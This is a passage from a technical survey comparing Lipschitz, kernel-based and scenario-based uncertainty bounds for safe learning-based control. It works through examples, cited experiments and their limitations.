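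For example, suppose the readings are again 1.0 at x = 0 and 1.8 at x = 1. With L = 1, the midpoint between the bounds stays at 1.0 until x = 0.1, rises with slope 1 until x = 0.9, and then stays at 1.8. With L = 8, it rises only between x = 0.45 and x = 0.55, with slope 8. The midpoint is flat near each reading because the same data point determines both bounds, so the terms in L cancel. A solver that starts on a plateau computes a gradient of zero and may stop, even though a different input would change the outcome.

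The convergence holds for the average squared difference but not for the largest difference. At x = 0.5 in the example, the midpoint is 1.4 for every L, while the nearest reading gives either 1.0 or 1.8. Maddalena and Jones prove the result for exact data and say that the derivation also works with bounded noise. They expect the plateaus to cause numerical trouble in predictive control but do not test this.

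They point to smooth substitutes for the midpoint function as a remedy. One standard construction replaces the minimum of n numbers a_i by

−(1/β) · log Σ_i exp(−β · a_i),

which lies below the true minimum by at most (log n)/β. Adding (log n)/β to it gives a smooth function that never falls below the original upper bound. With 1,000 data points and a permitted loss of 0.01, β has to be about 690. The tips of the cones need rounding too. Replacing each distance d by √(d² + δ²) does this and raises the upper bound by at most Lδ. The same steps, with signs reversed, give a smooth lower bound.

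Smoothing therefore widens the band slightly but keeps it valid. The plateaus remain because the smoothed midpoint is still almost flat there. A controller can instead predict with a different model, such as a neural network, and use the Lipschitz band only to bound that model's error. This bound is never smaller than half the band's width.

### Invariant sets from sampled transitions

Predictive control needs a terminal set, which can't be calculated from the equations when the dynamics are unknown. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) uses only recorded one-step transitions and a known Lipschitz constant to compute an *invariant set*, where the controller can keep the state forever once it starts there.

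They describe the set by a *barrier function* W, which is zero or negative inside the set and positive outside. For every state x in the sampled region, some input u must satisfy

W(f(x, u)) ≤ γ(x) · W(x),

where γ(x) is never negative. If W(x) ≤ 0, the right-hand side is also at most zero, so the next state is in the set too. Outside the set, a large γ(x) makes the condition easy to satisfy.

When the state has two coordinates, Strong and colleagues cover the region with triangles whose corners are the sampled states, and make W linear on each triangle. The corner values then determine W completely. Neural networks with rectified linear units are also piecewise linear, but an optimizer that chooses the corner values directly can treat the safety condition as a hard constraint.

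For each triangle i and each of its corners x_j, with recorded next state x_j⁺, the method checks that

W(x_j⁺) − γ_i · W(x_j) + G · L · c_i < 0.

Here G bounds the slope of W, and c_i is the largest distance between two corners of the triangle, including any difference between their inputs. The last term accounts for the unsampled states. A state x inside the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, and the controller applies the same weighted average of their inputs. The next state is then within L · c_i of each recorded next state, so the values of W at these states differ by at most G · L · c_i. Averaging the conditions at the corners gives the condition at x.

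The problem is nonconvex because W and the γ_i are both decision variables and are multiplied together. Strong and colleagues solve a series of convex approximations. The first approximations allow violations and reduce them to zero, and the later ones enlarge the set. The procedure may stop at a local optimum or fail to find a set.

| Simulated system | Lipschitz constant | Recorded transitions | Rounds until the first valid set |
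|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no input | 0.58 | 441 | 34 |
| Nonlinear, no input | 4.05 | 10,201 | 12 |
| Linear, one input | 0.58 for states, 1 for the input | 9,261 | 10 |

For the nonlinear system, the resulting set was larger than one derived from the equations using a simple quadratic function. For the linear system with an input, it came close to the largest possible invariant set. Strong and colleagues also tried adding samples where the optimizer needed them, mostly near the set's border. This took 453 transitions for the first system, more than the 441 in the regular grid.

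All three systems have two state coordinates, and the constants fit the equations closely. The slope of the nonlinear system reaches about 4.03 at a corner of the region, just below the constant of 4.05 that the method used. An engineer without the equations would need a larger constant and more data. Even with 10,201 samples 0.02 apart, L · c_i is about 0.115 on a region 2 units wide. A sampled state on the border of the set must therefore move at least 0.115 into the interior in one step. An invariant set fails the test if any border state maps back to the border, as Strong and colleagues acknowledge. With four state coordinates, the same spacing would require about 104 million samples.

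The printed conditions can also hold when a state could leave the sampled region. Suppose the state has one coordinate between −1 and 1, with samples every 0.5, and every recorded next state is 1. A barrier function equal to −1 everywhere has no slope, so the error term is zero and every check succeeds. But with L = 0.8, the state 0.25 could move to 1.2, outside the region. On a convex region, requiring W ≥ 0 along the whole edge prevents this. Each state in the set then has at least one corner whose recorded next state is more than L · c_i from the edge, so the state's own next state cannot leave the region.

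The method assumes exact measurements and no disturbances. If sensor error could shift each recorded next state by up to E, and disturbances of up to w_max affected both past and future transitions, the condition would need an extra term of G · (E + 2w_max). The border states would then have to move that much farther into the set.

### Filtering a learned controller

A safety filter checks the input that another controller proposes and replaces it if the next state might be unsafe. In *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems*, Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad (2025) use a Lipschitz bound in such a filter. They first train a controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward. During training, a predictive controller with a full model allows only safe inputs.

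In operation, the filter looks up stored transitions that started near the current state x and averages their inputs, giving closer ones more weight. For a stored transition from x̄ with input ū, it calculates how far the new next state could be from the stored one. If T is the time step, and L_x and L_u limit how strongly the state and the input affect the rate of change, the distance is at most

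(1 + T · L_x) · |x − x̄| + T · L_u · |u − ū|.

If the stored next state is more than this distance from every limit, the input passes the check. Otherwise the system uses a cautious default or retrains. The calculation needs no optimization, which matters for a controller that runs a thousand times per second.

This formula is sound if the constants are valid and both transitions experience the same disturbance, but the implemented filter does not guarantee either condition. Kostelac and colleagues estimate the constants at every step by changing each state component very slightly and measuring the effect. This gives the slope at one state, but the slope may be steeper between that state and the stored one. The estimate also requires evaluating the dynamics during operation, although they describe the filter as needing no model at that stage. The turbulence acting on the wing can also differ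 from that in the stored transition, and the bound has no term for this difference.

The separate check for each coordinate is also flawed because it limits a coordinate's deviation using only the initial difference in that coordinate and the difference in inputs. Suppose two wing states have the same height and equal inputs, but their vertical speeds differ by 0.1 metres per second. The check predicts no difference in height after one step, but the heights differ by 0.1 millimetres after one millisecond. The error is tiny at this speed, but it means that passing the check does not prove safety. Adding up the effects of all the coordinates would correct it.

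Kostelac and colleagues simulated a flexible aircraft wing in turbulence 1,000 times. Each run lasted ten seconds, the first five of them turbulent.

| Average over 1,000 runs | Predictive control alone | Reinforcement learning alone | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest vertical deviation (mm) | 8.0 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Largest angle of attack (degrees) | 2.28 | 2.18 | 1.73 |
| Settling time, vertical motion (s) | 2.47 | 3.77 | 2.02 |
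| Settling time, angle of attack (s) | 0.83 | 2.73 | 0.98 |

The combined method performed best on three of the four measures. None of the measures counts broken limits or interventions by the filter, so the results are evidence that the method controls well, but not that its safety guarantee works.

### Adaptive control and fault detection

Some controllers need only one-step predictions. In *model-reference adaptive control*, the engineer chooses a reference model with the desired behaviour, and the controller makes the real system follow it. If the input adds directly to the unknown part of the dynamics, the controller can subtract the predicted value of that part and add ordinary feedback. Suppose the feedback shrinks the tracking error by a factor ρ at each step. The tracking error then obeys

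t_{k+1} ≤ ρ · t_k + b.

This is the earlier recursion with L replaced by ρ, which the engineer chooses. With b = 0.05, the error settles at or below 0.5 for ρ = 0.9 and at or below 0.1 for ρ = 0.5. A smaller ρ requires a stronger reaction to each error, which the actuators must be able to deliver.

Calliess tested LACKI in such a controller on the simulated fighter aircraft described earlier. Across a range of simulated dynamics, it outperformed controllers based on Gaussian processes and neural networks in prediction, tracking and computing speed. Calliess also proved tracking guarantees for such systems in discrete time. LACKI's estimate of L was too low in the flight examined earlier, so the good tracking is evidence that the midpoint prediction was accurate but not that the band around it was valid.

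The bounds can also show that a system has changed. In *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction*, Jin, Khajenejad and Yong (2020) compute bound functions from old data and then observe a new trajectory. They search for states, disturbances and sensor errors that fit both the trajectory and the bounds. If none exist, and L and the noise bounds are valid, the trajectory cannot come from the original system. If some exist, the test is inconclusive, because many other systems also fit the bounds. When distances are measured with the max-norm or the 1-norm, the bounds are piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer solver can do the search.

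They tried this test on a simulated swarm of three vehicles. In the old data, the vehicles steered toward the centre of the swarm, and in the 20 new trajectories they steered away from it. The test rejected none of the new trajectories with the smallest data sets, and it rejected more as the data grew toward 208 points. Using only the old data closest to each new state made the test much faster but somewhat less able to detect the change. This shortcut could not cause a false alarm, because leaving out data only widens the band.

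A Lipschitz constant that is too small can cause a false alarm. When L is unknown, Jin and colleagues use an estimate similar to LACKI's and argue that, with enough data, it is close to the true constant with high probability. The theorem they cite shows only that few randomly drawn pairs of readings will exceed the estimated slope, so a rare steep stretch is still possible. For a safety monitor, a false alarm is usually acceptable, because it means that either the system or the assumptions differ from what the engineer believed, and the controller should switch to a cautious fallback either way.

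### Are uniform Lipschitz bounds too conservative?

Modares and colleagues argue that they are. A common way to control a nonlinear system is to treat its nonlinear terms as a disturbance, limited by a single Lipschitz constant, and to choose a controller that cancels as much of them as possible. They show with a simple system,

x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k − 0.2x_k³ + u_k,

that this can remove something useful. Without any input, the range from −1 to 0 is invariant, because the right-hand side increases with x and maps −1 to −1 and 0 to 0. The Lipschitz design cancels the cubic term. The remaining linear part would move −1 to −1.2, so the controller then has to spend further effort to keep the state in the range.

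Modares and colleagues point out that the first condition they propose, which is based on curvature, cannot certify this range without control input either. But an engineer who knows only that f never decreases can certify it from exact readings at −1 and 0, which prove that every state between them stays between them. If the engineer knows only a Lipschitz constant, no finite number of readings is enough, because even the slightest uncertainty about f near −1 means the state might leave.

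A single Lipschitz constant also overstates how much known terms can change. Between 0 and 1, x³ rises by 1, but its steepest slope is 3, so the Lipschitz bound allows a rise of 3. Modares and colleagues instead use the curvature of the known terms, and divide the region into cells so that each cell needs only a small correction. Their simulated system has three state coordinates and no disturbances, and the controller learns from 20 recorded transitions. All methods had to certify a box around the equilibrium.

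| Method | Half-width of the largest certified box | Largest certified coefficient of the first cubic term |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | 0.605 | 0.04 |
| Curvature, one cell, correction by direction | 1.39 | 0.159 |
| Curvature, 8 cells | 2.29 | 5.23 |
| Curvature, 64 cells | 2.51 | 7.52 |

The box with 64 cells is 4.1 times as wide as the one from the Lipschitz bound and has about 71 times its volume. Disturbances reduce the advantage. With eight cells, the half-width fell to 1.78 for disturbances of up to 0.005 and to 1.37 for up to 0.01, and the method certified none of the tested box sizes for up to 0.03.

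The comparison is fair to the extent that both methods are given the nonlinear terms that occur and lack only their coefficients, but it does not test Lipschitz interpolation. The baseline measures everything from the equilibrium, much as if there were one data point at zero, while bound functions computed from many readings measure from each reading. The curvature method also has no guarantee if the system contains a term missing from the list, and an engineer who knows only L and E cannot use it.

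Local constants like Beliakov's make these bounds much less conservative. Splitting the range from 0 to 1 into four equal intervals, each with its own constant, lowers the bound on the rise of x³ from 3 to 1.41. In the nonlinear example of Strong and colleagues, the slope near the origin is about 0.5, but their method applied a constant of 4.05 everywhere, about eight times as large.

Separate constants for each coordinate can make an even larger difference over several steps. Suppose the first state coordinate depends on itself with constant 0.9 and on the second with constant 1, while the second depends only on itself, with constant 0.5. In the max-norm, a single constant for the system has to be 1.9, so with b = 0.05 the error limit after ten steps is 34. Tracking the two errors separately gives limits of 0.89 for the first coordinate and 0.10 for the second. The single constant gives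 a much larger limit because it allows for a feedback loop between the coordinates that does not exist.

The engineer can also use a *nominal model* and bound only the part of the dynamics it leaves out, as in Milanese and Novara's heater test. Suppose x_{k+1} = g(x_k) + u_k, and we know from physics that the slope of g lies between 0.8 and 1.2. With the nominal model g(x) ≈ x, the remainder g(x) − x has a Lipschitz constant of 0.2, compared with 1.2 for g itself.

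This also makes feedback effective. Let the controller add a correction of −(x_k − p_k) to the planned input at each step, where p_k is the planned state. The correction cancels the nominal part of the error, so that

r_{k+1} = 0.2 · r_k + b.

With b = 0.05, the error never exceeds 0.0625, compared with 1.30 after ten steps without feedback. A Lipschitz constant limits the size of a slope but not its sign, so if the engineer knew only that L = 1.2, the slope could also be −1.2. The same correction would then make it −2.2, and the error would grow faster than it would without feedback. The engineer therefore cannot choose the direction of the correction from the Lipschitz constant alone.

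In this example, the planned input has to stay at least 0.0625 away from the actuator's limits to leave room for the corrections. Any error in measuring the state adds directly to the next state through the feedback.

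## Comparisons with kernel-based and scenario-based bounds

A Lipschitz constant limits how steep a function can be but allows kinks. An engineer who can justify a stronger or different assumption may get a narrower uncertainty band from the same data.

### From an RKHS norm to a Lipschitz constant

The usual stronger assumption is that f lies in the RKHS of a chosen kernel k and that its norm ‖f‖_k is at most a known number B. This already limits how fast f can change. In an RKHS, f(x) is the inner product of f with the function k(·, x), so f(x) − f(x') is the inner product of f with k(·, x) − k(·, x'). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

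|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ ‖f‖_k · d_k(x, x'),

where d_k(x, x')² = k(x, x) + k(x', x') − 2k(x, x').

The function f is Lipschitz with constant B under the kernel metric d_k, so the earlier bound functions apply with B and d_k in place of L and d. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) uses this Lipschitz inequality to expand the safe set, so its version of SafeOpt needs no separate Lipschitz constant.

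The choice of kernel determines what the inequality means in terms of the ordinary distance r between two inputs. For the squared-exponential kernel exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)) with length scale ℓ,

d_k² = 2(1 − exp(−r²/(2ℓ²))) ≤ r²/ℓ²,

because 1 − e^(−z) never exceeds z. Every function with norm at most B therefore has Lipschitz constant B/ℓ. For the Matérn-1/2 kernel exp(−r/ℓ), the same step gives d_k² ≤ 2r/ℓ, so f is Hölder continuous with α = 1/2 and H = B√(2/ℓ).

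These constants can be large. The random test functions of Fiedler and colleagues had norm 10 and a length scale of about 0.14, which gives L ≈ 71. Some functions with that norm reach this slope, but others are much flatter, so an engineer who can bound the slope directly will often find a smaller L.

A Lipschitz constant L does not imply a bound B on the RKHS norm. For example, a tent-shaped function with slopes of 1 and −1 has L = 1, but every function in the squared-exponential RKHS is infinitely differentiable, so the tent is outside that space and no finite B holds for it.

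### What smoothness gains between samples

The tightest upper limit at x is the largest value that any function with norm at most B can take at x while fitting every reading to within E. The upper bound function u(x) is defined the same way, except that the Lipschitz condition replaces the norm bound.

Suppose the squared-exponential kernel has ℓ = 1 and the norm bound is B = 1, so that L = 1, and exact readings at x = −0.2 and x = 0.2 are both 0. Under the Lipschitz condition, f(0) can be as large as 0.2, because f can rise with slope 1 from the first sample to x = 0 and fall with slope −1 to the second. Under the norm bound, f(0) can be at most 0.028, because the bound limits curvature as well as slope, so a function that rises from zero has to level off gradually before it can fall back.

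Halving the sample spacing halves the Lipschitz half-width to 0.1 and reduces the kernel half-width by a factor of four, to 0.007. At the original spacing, adding two readings of 0 farther away, at −0.6 and 0.6, leaves the Lipschitz half-width at 0.2 but reduces the kernel half-width from 0.028 to 0.003.

Noise removes much of this advantage. With E = 0.1 and the two original readings, the half-widths are 0.30 and 0.13. More readings of 0 cannot bring the kernel half-width below 0.1, because the function 0.1 · k(·, x) has norm 0.1, equals 0.1 at x and fits all the readings.

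A cautious guess for B also widens the kernel band. Suppose the engineer knows that L = 1 but only that B is at most 10. With exact readings at −0.2 and 0.2, the kernel half-width is 0.28, compared with 0.2 for the Lipschitz band. At half the spacing, the kernel band is narrower, with a half-width of 0.07 compared with 0.1. An engineer who trusts both assumptions can combine the two bands, just as with Lipschitz and Hölder limits.

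The true function can lie far outside the kernel band if the smoothness assumption is wrong. For example, if the true function is the tent, f(0) is 0.2, about seven times the band's limit of 0.028.

### Computing the deterministic kernel band

A norm involves all of a function's values at once, so the tightest kernel band has no simple formula like the one for u(x). Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, compute it with familiar GP formulas. Choose any positive numbers σ_i, one for each reading. Every function that satisfies the norm bound and the noise bound also satisfies

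‖f‖_k² + Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i))²/σ_i² ≤ B² + Σ_i E²/σ_i².

This replaces many constraints with one quadratic constraint, and completing the square gives

f(x) ≤ μ_σ(x) + β_σ · s_σ(x), with β_σ² = B² + Σ_i E²/σ_i² − yᵀ(K + S)⁻¹y.

Here S is the diagonal matrix of the σ_i², and μ_σ and s_σ are the mean and standard deviation of a GP that treats σ_i² as the noise variance of reading i. The σ_i are free parameters, not estimates of the sensor's noise. Every choice of them gives a valid limit, and the lowest of these limits is the tightest.

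For example, let B = 1 and E = 0.1, with a single reading of 0.5 and a kernel scaled to k(x, x) = 1. At the sampled input, the tightest upper limit is 0.6. The formula gives 0.627 with σ = 0.1 and 0.601 with σ = 0.02. A controller can therefore stop searching for good σ_i at any time and still have a safe bound.

If β_σ² is negative for some choice of σ_i, no function with norm at most B fits the readings to within E. This test is the kernel counterpart of the consistency condition for L and E. Like that condition, it can refute the assumed B and E but not confirm them, because a function with a larger norm always fits the same data.

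Lahr and colleagues review earlier work that covered special cases. In 2021, Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones published a closed formula that adds limits on the interpolation error and the effect of noise. The two worst cases need not occur together, so the sum can be wider than necessary. In 2023, Scharnhorst and co-workers solved the full optimization problem for a single noise bound E. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian generalized the 2021 type of formula in 2025.

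A 2025 paper by Lahr and co-workers treats *energy-bounded* noise, where the squared errors sum to at most a known total, and needs only one σ. An engineer who knows only that each of n errors is at most E would have to set that total to nE², which for 100 readings would allow a single error of 10E. The 2026 bound covers both noise models, functions with several outputs, and noise limits that depend on direction.

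Lahr and colleagues tested it on a simulated quadrotor in wind, estimating two components of the quadrotor's acceleration as functions of tilt angle. Horizontal gusts could reach 4.0 and vertical gusts only 0.5, but the older methods use a single noise bound, so it had to be 4.0 in every direction. In the table, an excess width of 0 means the bound is as tight as possible, and any value above 1 means it is looser than the one B gives without any data.

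| Method | Noise limit | Mean excess width, 100 measurements | Mean time (s) | Mean excess width, 1,000 measurements | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full optimization | By direction | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 303 |
| 100 gradient steps on the σ_i | By direction | 0.00 | 1.46 | 0.15 | 5.10 |
| Scharnhorst and co-workers | Uniform | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 2.68 |
| Closed formula of Reed and co-workers | Uniform | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.05 |

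The closed formula's largest excess was 2.09 with 100 measurements and 1.30 with 1,000, so at some inputs the engineer would have done better to ignore the data. The method of Scharnhorst and co-workers is optimal for uniform noise limits, so its excess of about 0.2 comes from describing the wind too crudely. A Lipschitz band could be wider than necessary for the same reason.

This test included only kernel methods, so the results do not show how a Lipschitz band would have performed on the same data. The comparison of SafeOpt with LoSBO tested both on the same functions, but it measured how well they searched, not how wide their bands were.

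### Why the norm is hard to supply

One problem with the norm bound, which Fiedler and colleagues had already criticized as hard to obtain, is that the norm depends on the kernel as well as on the function. Take the bell curve f(x) = exp(−x²/2) and a squared-exponential kernel with length scale ℓ. The squared norm of f is

1/(ℓ · √(2 − ℓ²)) for ℓ < √2.

The function's RKHS norm is 1 for a kernel lengthscale of ℓ = 1, about 2.7 for ℓ = 0.1, and about 1.9 for ℓ = 1.4. For ℓ = 1.42 the function is not in the RKHS, so no bound B on its norm is valid. The function's steepest slope is 0.61 regardless of the kernel.

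Fiedler and colleagues warn about this kind of mismatch. The bounds require f itself to be in the RKHS, and the wrong length scale can exclude it. This can happen even with a kernel whose RKHS functions can approximate every continuous function on a bounded, closed domain as closely as desired. Refitting the length scale during the search also changes the meaning of B.

### Estimating the norm from random functions

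The method of Tokmak and colleagues, described earlier, replaces a guessed norm with an estimate from random functions that fit the readings. In each trial of their experiments, they generate 1,000 such functions and sort them by norm. If they accept a 10% risk of underestimating the true norm, at 99% confidence in the sampling, they can ignore nearly 80 of the largest norms when setting the estimate. A neural network also predicts the norm, but its prediction can only raise the estimate, so the guarantee does not depend on the network.

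If the GP's own bounds also have a 1% failure rate, the theorem guarantees a safe search with probability at least 0.9 · 0.99 ≈ 89%, again at 99% confidence in the sampling.

The guarantee holds only if the random functions are representative of the true function, and the user's settings determine their distribution. In the experiments over the whole input range, each random function was a weighted sum of about 500 kernels, with most weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Before any fitting, such sums have a norm of about √(500/3) ≈ 13, and doubling the range of the weights would double this norm. Measurements reduce the influence of these settings, but few are available at the start of a search, when safety matters most.

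In a test on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, the method underestimated two of the norms (1%), well within the permitted 10%. The true norms were below the typical starting value of 13, so the test was fairly easy. On another function, with a true norm of 5, the method stayed safe and found the best setting. SafeOpt tried unsafe settings with an assumed norm of 1, and with an assumed norm of 25 it did not find the best setting in the available trials.

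Tokmak and colleagues also tuned corrections to six simulated controllers with up to eight parameters. Their method improved all six without a violation, while SafeOpt with a small norm caused frequent violations, including crashes of a simulated lunar lander. Part of the success in high dimensions came from estimating a separate norm in small cubes around the tested settings. With their Matérn-3/2 kernel, this local norm can be smaller than the global one, since the function may be roughest outside the cube. With a squared-exponential kernel, the two norms would be equal, because the function's values in any small cube determine the whole function.

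### What random noise adds

Independent errors partly cancel, so an engineer who accepts some probability of failure can use a tighter bound. The GP mean at x is a weighted sum of the readings, so the errors e_i shift it by their sum under the same weights. With 100 equal weights of 0.01, errors bounded by E can shift the mean by E in the worst case. If the errors are independent with mean zero, the shift is typically at most E/10 times a factor that depends on the permitted failure probability.

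*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) builds its bounds on this idea. Each bound is the sum of two terms. One is proportional to B and accounts for what the samples leave unknown about f, and the other accounts for the noise. The paper first bounds the noise term at the points of a grid, then uses the continuity of the kernel to extend that bound to the inputs in between.

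The factor depends strongly on what the engineer knows about the noise. With 1,000 grid points, a single fixed data set and a failure rate of 0.001, it is about 5.5 for *sub-Gaussian* noise, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The noise term in the example with 100 equal weights is then about 0.55E, apart from a small correction for the grid. If the engineer knows only the variance, the factor is about 1,400 and the bound is useless. Teutsch and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer another bound for heavy-tailed noise. Their method discards very large readings but requires a limit on the size of f.

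Their proof treats the sampled inputs as fixed. A safe optimizer chooses each input after seeing earlier measurements, so its inputs depend on the noise in those measurements, and the theorem does not directly cover it. The deterministic bounds still hold when inputs are chosen this way.

Teutsch and colleagues compared their sub-Gaussian bound with two older probabilistic bounds in a simulated control task. The next state was 0.5x + u − 1 plus an unknown term, exp(−x²) · sin(10x), and the controller had to keep it at or above 0.05x. The success rate was the share of 1,000 states at which the controller could find an input it could certify as safe. A 2013 bound by Abbasi-Yadkori gave the lowest success rate throughout. A 2021 bound by Fiedler and co-workers beat the new bound by less than 1.1% when there was little data, but the new bound did better as data accumulated. After 1,000 readings,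 the controller certified the largest range of states and had the lowest control costs when it used the new bound.

Teutsch and colleagues set the norm bound too low in this test, using B = 1 with the kernel exp(−(x − x')²/0.005). The unknown term is about 0.976 at x = 0.157 and −0.976 at x = −0.157, and the kernel between these two inputs is practically zero. The term's norm is therefore at least √(2 · 0.976²) ≈ 1.38, and a full calculation gives about 2.4. None of the three bounds had a valid guarantee, although the comparison still shows which is tightest for a given B. The norm bound was wrong even though the formula for f was known, and an engineer without the formula would have little chance of checking such a bound.

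### Sampling possible noise

The *scenario approach* replaces a formula for the worst case with random samples, or scenarios. In their 2025 work on noise, Tokmak and colleagues assume they can sample from the true noise distribution. In each trial, they draw several errors and use the largest as the noise bound. For one unknown function, a 10% chance of exceeding this bound and 99.9% overall confidence, they need 71 samples in the first trial and 171 in the 200th. The method works for heavy-tailed noise and noise that varies with the input, but it still requires a known norm.

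The 10% applies to each trial separately. Over 20 independent trials, the probability that every error stays within its bound could be as low as 12%. The GP band holds as long as the sum of the squared errors stays within its limit. This is far more likely for Gaussian noise, but the proof does not establish how likely.

Tokmak and colleagues tuned two parameters of a simulated Franka robot arm over 200 trials without a violation. In an artificial test with heavy-tailed noise, their method also stayed safe while a standard algorithm did not. However, the standard algorithm was set to a noise level of 0.00001, while the scale of the real noise was 0.1 at the middle of the input range. The test shows that a badly wrong noise level is dangerous, and a Lipschitz band with an equally wrong E would also be unsafe.

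### Sampling whole functions

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) use neither the norm nor the Lipschitz constant in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*. They describe f on a finite list of settings as a weighted sum of chosen basis functions with random weights. For each scenario, they draw a set of weights and a set of measurement errors, then change the weights as little as possible so that the function fits the readings minus those errors. At each setting, the band runs from the smallest to the largest value across all scenarios.

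With 1,000 settings, the band has 2,000 free values, an upper and a lower one at each setting. To guarantee with 99.9% confidence that f has less than a 10% chance of leaving the band anywhere, the basic scenario theorem requires 21,338 scenarios. In the example of Tokmak and colleagues, only 41 of these touched the edge of the band. A refined theorem uses the number of such scenarios, counted after sampling. It needed 674 scenarios for the final band and 1,877 in total, and its band was narrower over most of the range.

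The scenario method's basis functions may have jumps. With Haar wavelets, which are step functions, the band contained a discontinuous test function after one reading and after 15. A Lipschitz band can also allow for jumps, and this requires only a limit on their size. The scenario method requires more detailed knowledge, because the basis functions determine where jumps can occur and the weights determine how large they tend to be.

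The guarantee requires that, given the readings, the true function be another draw from the same distribution as the scenarios. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this is a modelling assumption. Their distribution generally differs even from the one that Bayes' rule would give for the same random weights. The guarantee also covers only the listed settings, not those between grid points.

The method was tested on a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pendulum is attached to the arm's end. Two of the four gains of the controller that balances the pendulum upright were tuned on a grid of 10,201 settings. The arm had to stay within 90 degrees of its central position and the pendulum within 45 degrees of upright. In 20 trials neither angle exceeded its limit, and the tuned controller let the pendulum swing much less than the initial controller did.

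If the trials are independent, twenty safe trials are compatible at the 95% level with a failure rate of up to 14% per trial. The theorem permits a 10% risk of violation in each trial, or an average of two violations in 20. The experiment therefore shows that the method is practical but provides weak evidence that the assumed distribution was right.

The earlier norm-estimation method had also tuned two gains of a Furuta pendulum, in 30 trials without a violation. Both experiments used the same type of kernel and scaled the settings from 0 to 1, but the earlier one used a length scale of 0.2 and the later one used 0.01. They measured somewhat different quantities, so the two values need not agree. But both runs were safe, so a safe run gives little information about whether the length scale was right.

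### The assumptions side by side

The percentages in the table are those from the experiments above.

| Band | Assumption | Guarantee | Between samples | Cost | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz or Hölder | L, or H and α, plus E | Certain | Widens by up to L · r or H · r^α at distance r from a sample | n distances per query | With L too small, the error is at most the shortfall in L times the distance to the data point used |
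| Deterministic kernel | Kernel, B and E | Certain | Much narrower for smooth functions | An optimization per query, up to minutes for 1,000 measurements | A kink or a wrong length scale can make the band several times too narrow |
| Probabilistic kernel | Kernel, B and the type of noise | Probability of at least 1 − δ | Uses smoothness, and averaging reduces the noise | GP formulas | The stated failure rate no longer applies |
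| Kernel with estimated norm | Kernel, type of noise, and a true norm that behaves like the random ones | 89% for the whole search, at 99% confidence | As for the probabilistic kernel band | 1,000 random functions per trial and region | The estimated norm can be too small, most easily when readings are few |
| Kernel with sampled noise | Kernel, B and a noise distribution to sample from | 90% per trial for the noise bound, at 99.9% confidence | As for the probabilistic kernel band, but wider under heavy noise | Tens to hundreds of noise samples per trial | Real errors exceed the sampled ones more often than stated |
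| Sampled functions | A distribution for whole functions and for the noise | 90% per trial on the listed settings, at 99.9% confidence | Follows the sampled functions, including jumps | Hundreds to thousands of functions per trial | The band leaves out behaviour that the samples never show |
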